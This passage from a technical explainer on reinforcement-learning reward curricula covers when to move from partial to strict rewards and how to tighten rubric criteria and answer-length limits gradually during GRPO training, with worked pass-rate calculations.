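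It is safer to switch once the partial reward has leveled off and several full passes have appeared in recent steps. The trainer shouldn't wait for a large share of mixed groups, because Sun and colleagues' successful run switched when such groups were still very rare. If the partial reward levels off without any full passes, the model needs easier or related problems. When Sun and colleagues tried this, practice on one related family of problems led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, but practice on another family of similar difficulty did not.

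Switching can also remove useful distinctions. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), repairs that compiled but were still wrong earned partial credit. The researchers split one training run at step 239 and removed this middle level of reward from one branch. Less informative rewards were associated with agents ending their attempts less reliably.

### Raising the standard as the policy improves

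A designer can add requirements gradually instead of making one large switch. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) starts with one criterion and adds another after a fixed number of steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria each of the earlier three has a weight of 1/6. The schedule adds the next criterion whether or not the policy has learned the previous one.

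*RuCL* (2026) instead gradually increases the weight on harder criteria, then holds it constant. This assumes a policy must learn the easy criteria before it can meet the hard ones, which is plausible when a conclusion depends on reading a chart correctly, but less so for unrelated constraints such as length and format.

The policy's progress can also trigger the change. *AdaC-GRPO* keeps the reward strict but postpones hard puzzles until the policy's estimated accuracy on them rises above a minimum. The moving cutoffs in molecular design followed a running average of earlier molecules' properties, so they tightened as the policy improved.

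The same idea works for a limit on answer length. Suppose answers average 900 words with a standard deviation of 100, and the real limit is 500. Only about one answer in 32,000 would meet it. With a temporary limit of 850 words, 31% of answers pass, and 95% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. The trainer can lower the limit by 50 words each time the pass rate reaches 50%, which returns the pass rate to about 31% if the spread stays the same. Seven such steps bring the limit down to 500 words.

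Tightening the limit too quickly makes passes rare again. If the trainer lowered it by 200 words at once when half the answers passed, only 2.3% would still pass, and 83% of groups of eight would contain no pass. A limit that follows the policy's average also loosens whenever the policy gets worse. The trainer can prevent this by letting the limit move only towards the real one.

Loosening one threshold also does little if other constraints still prevent full passes. If answers meet the temporary length limit 31% of the time and each of the other three constraints 50% of the time, the full-pass rate is 3.9%, and only 27% of groups of eight answers contain a full pass. The trigger should therefore depend on both the full-pass rate under the temporary limits and the pass rate for the constraint being tightened.
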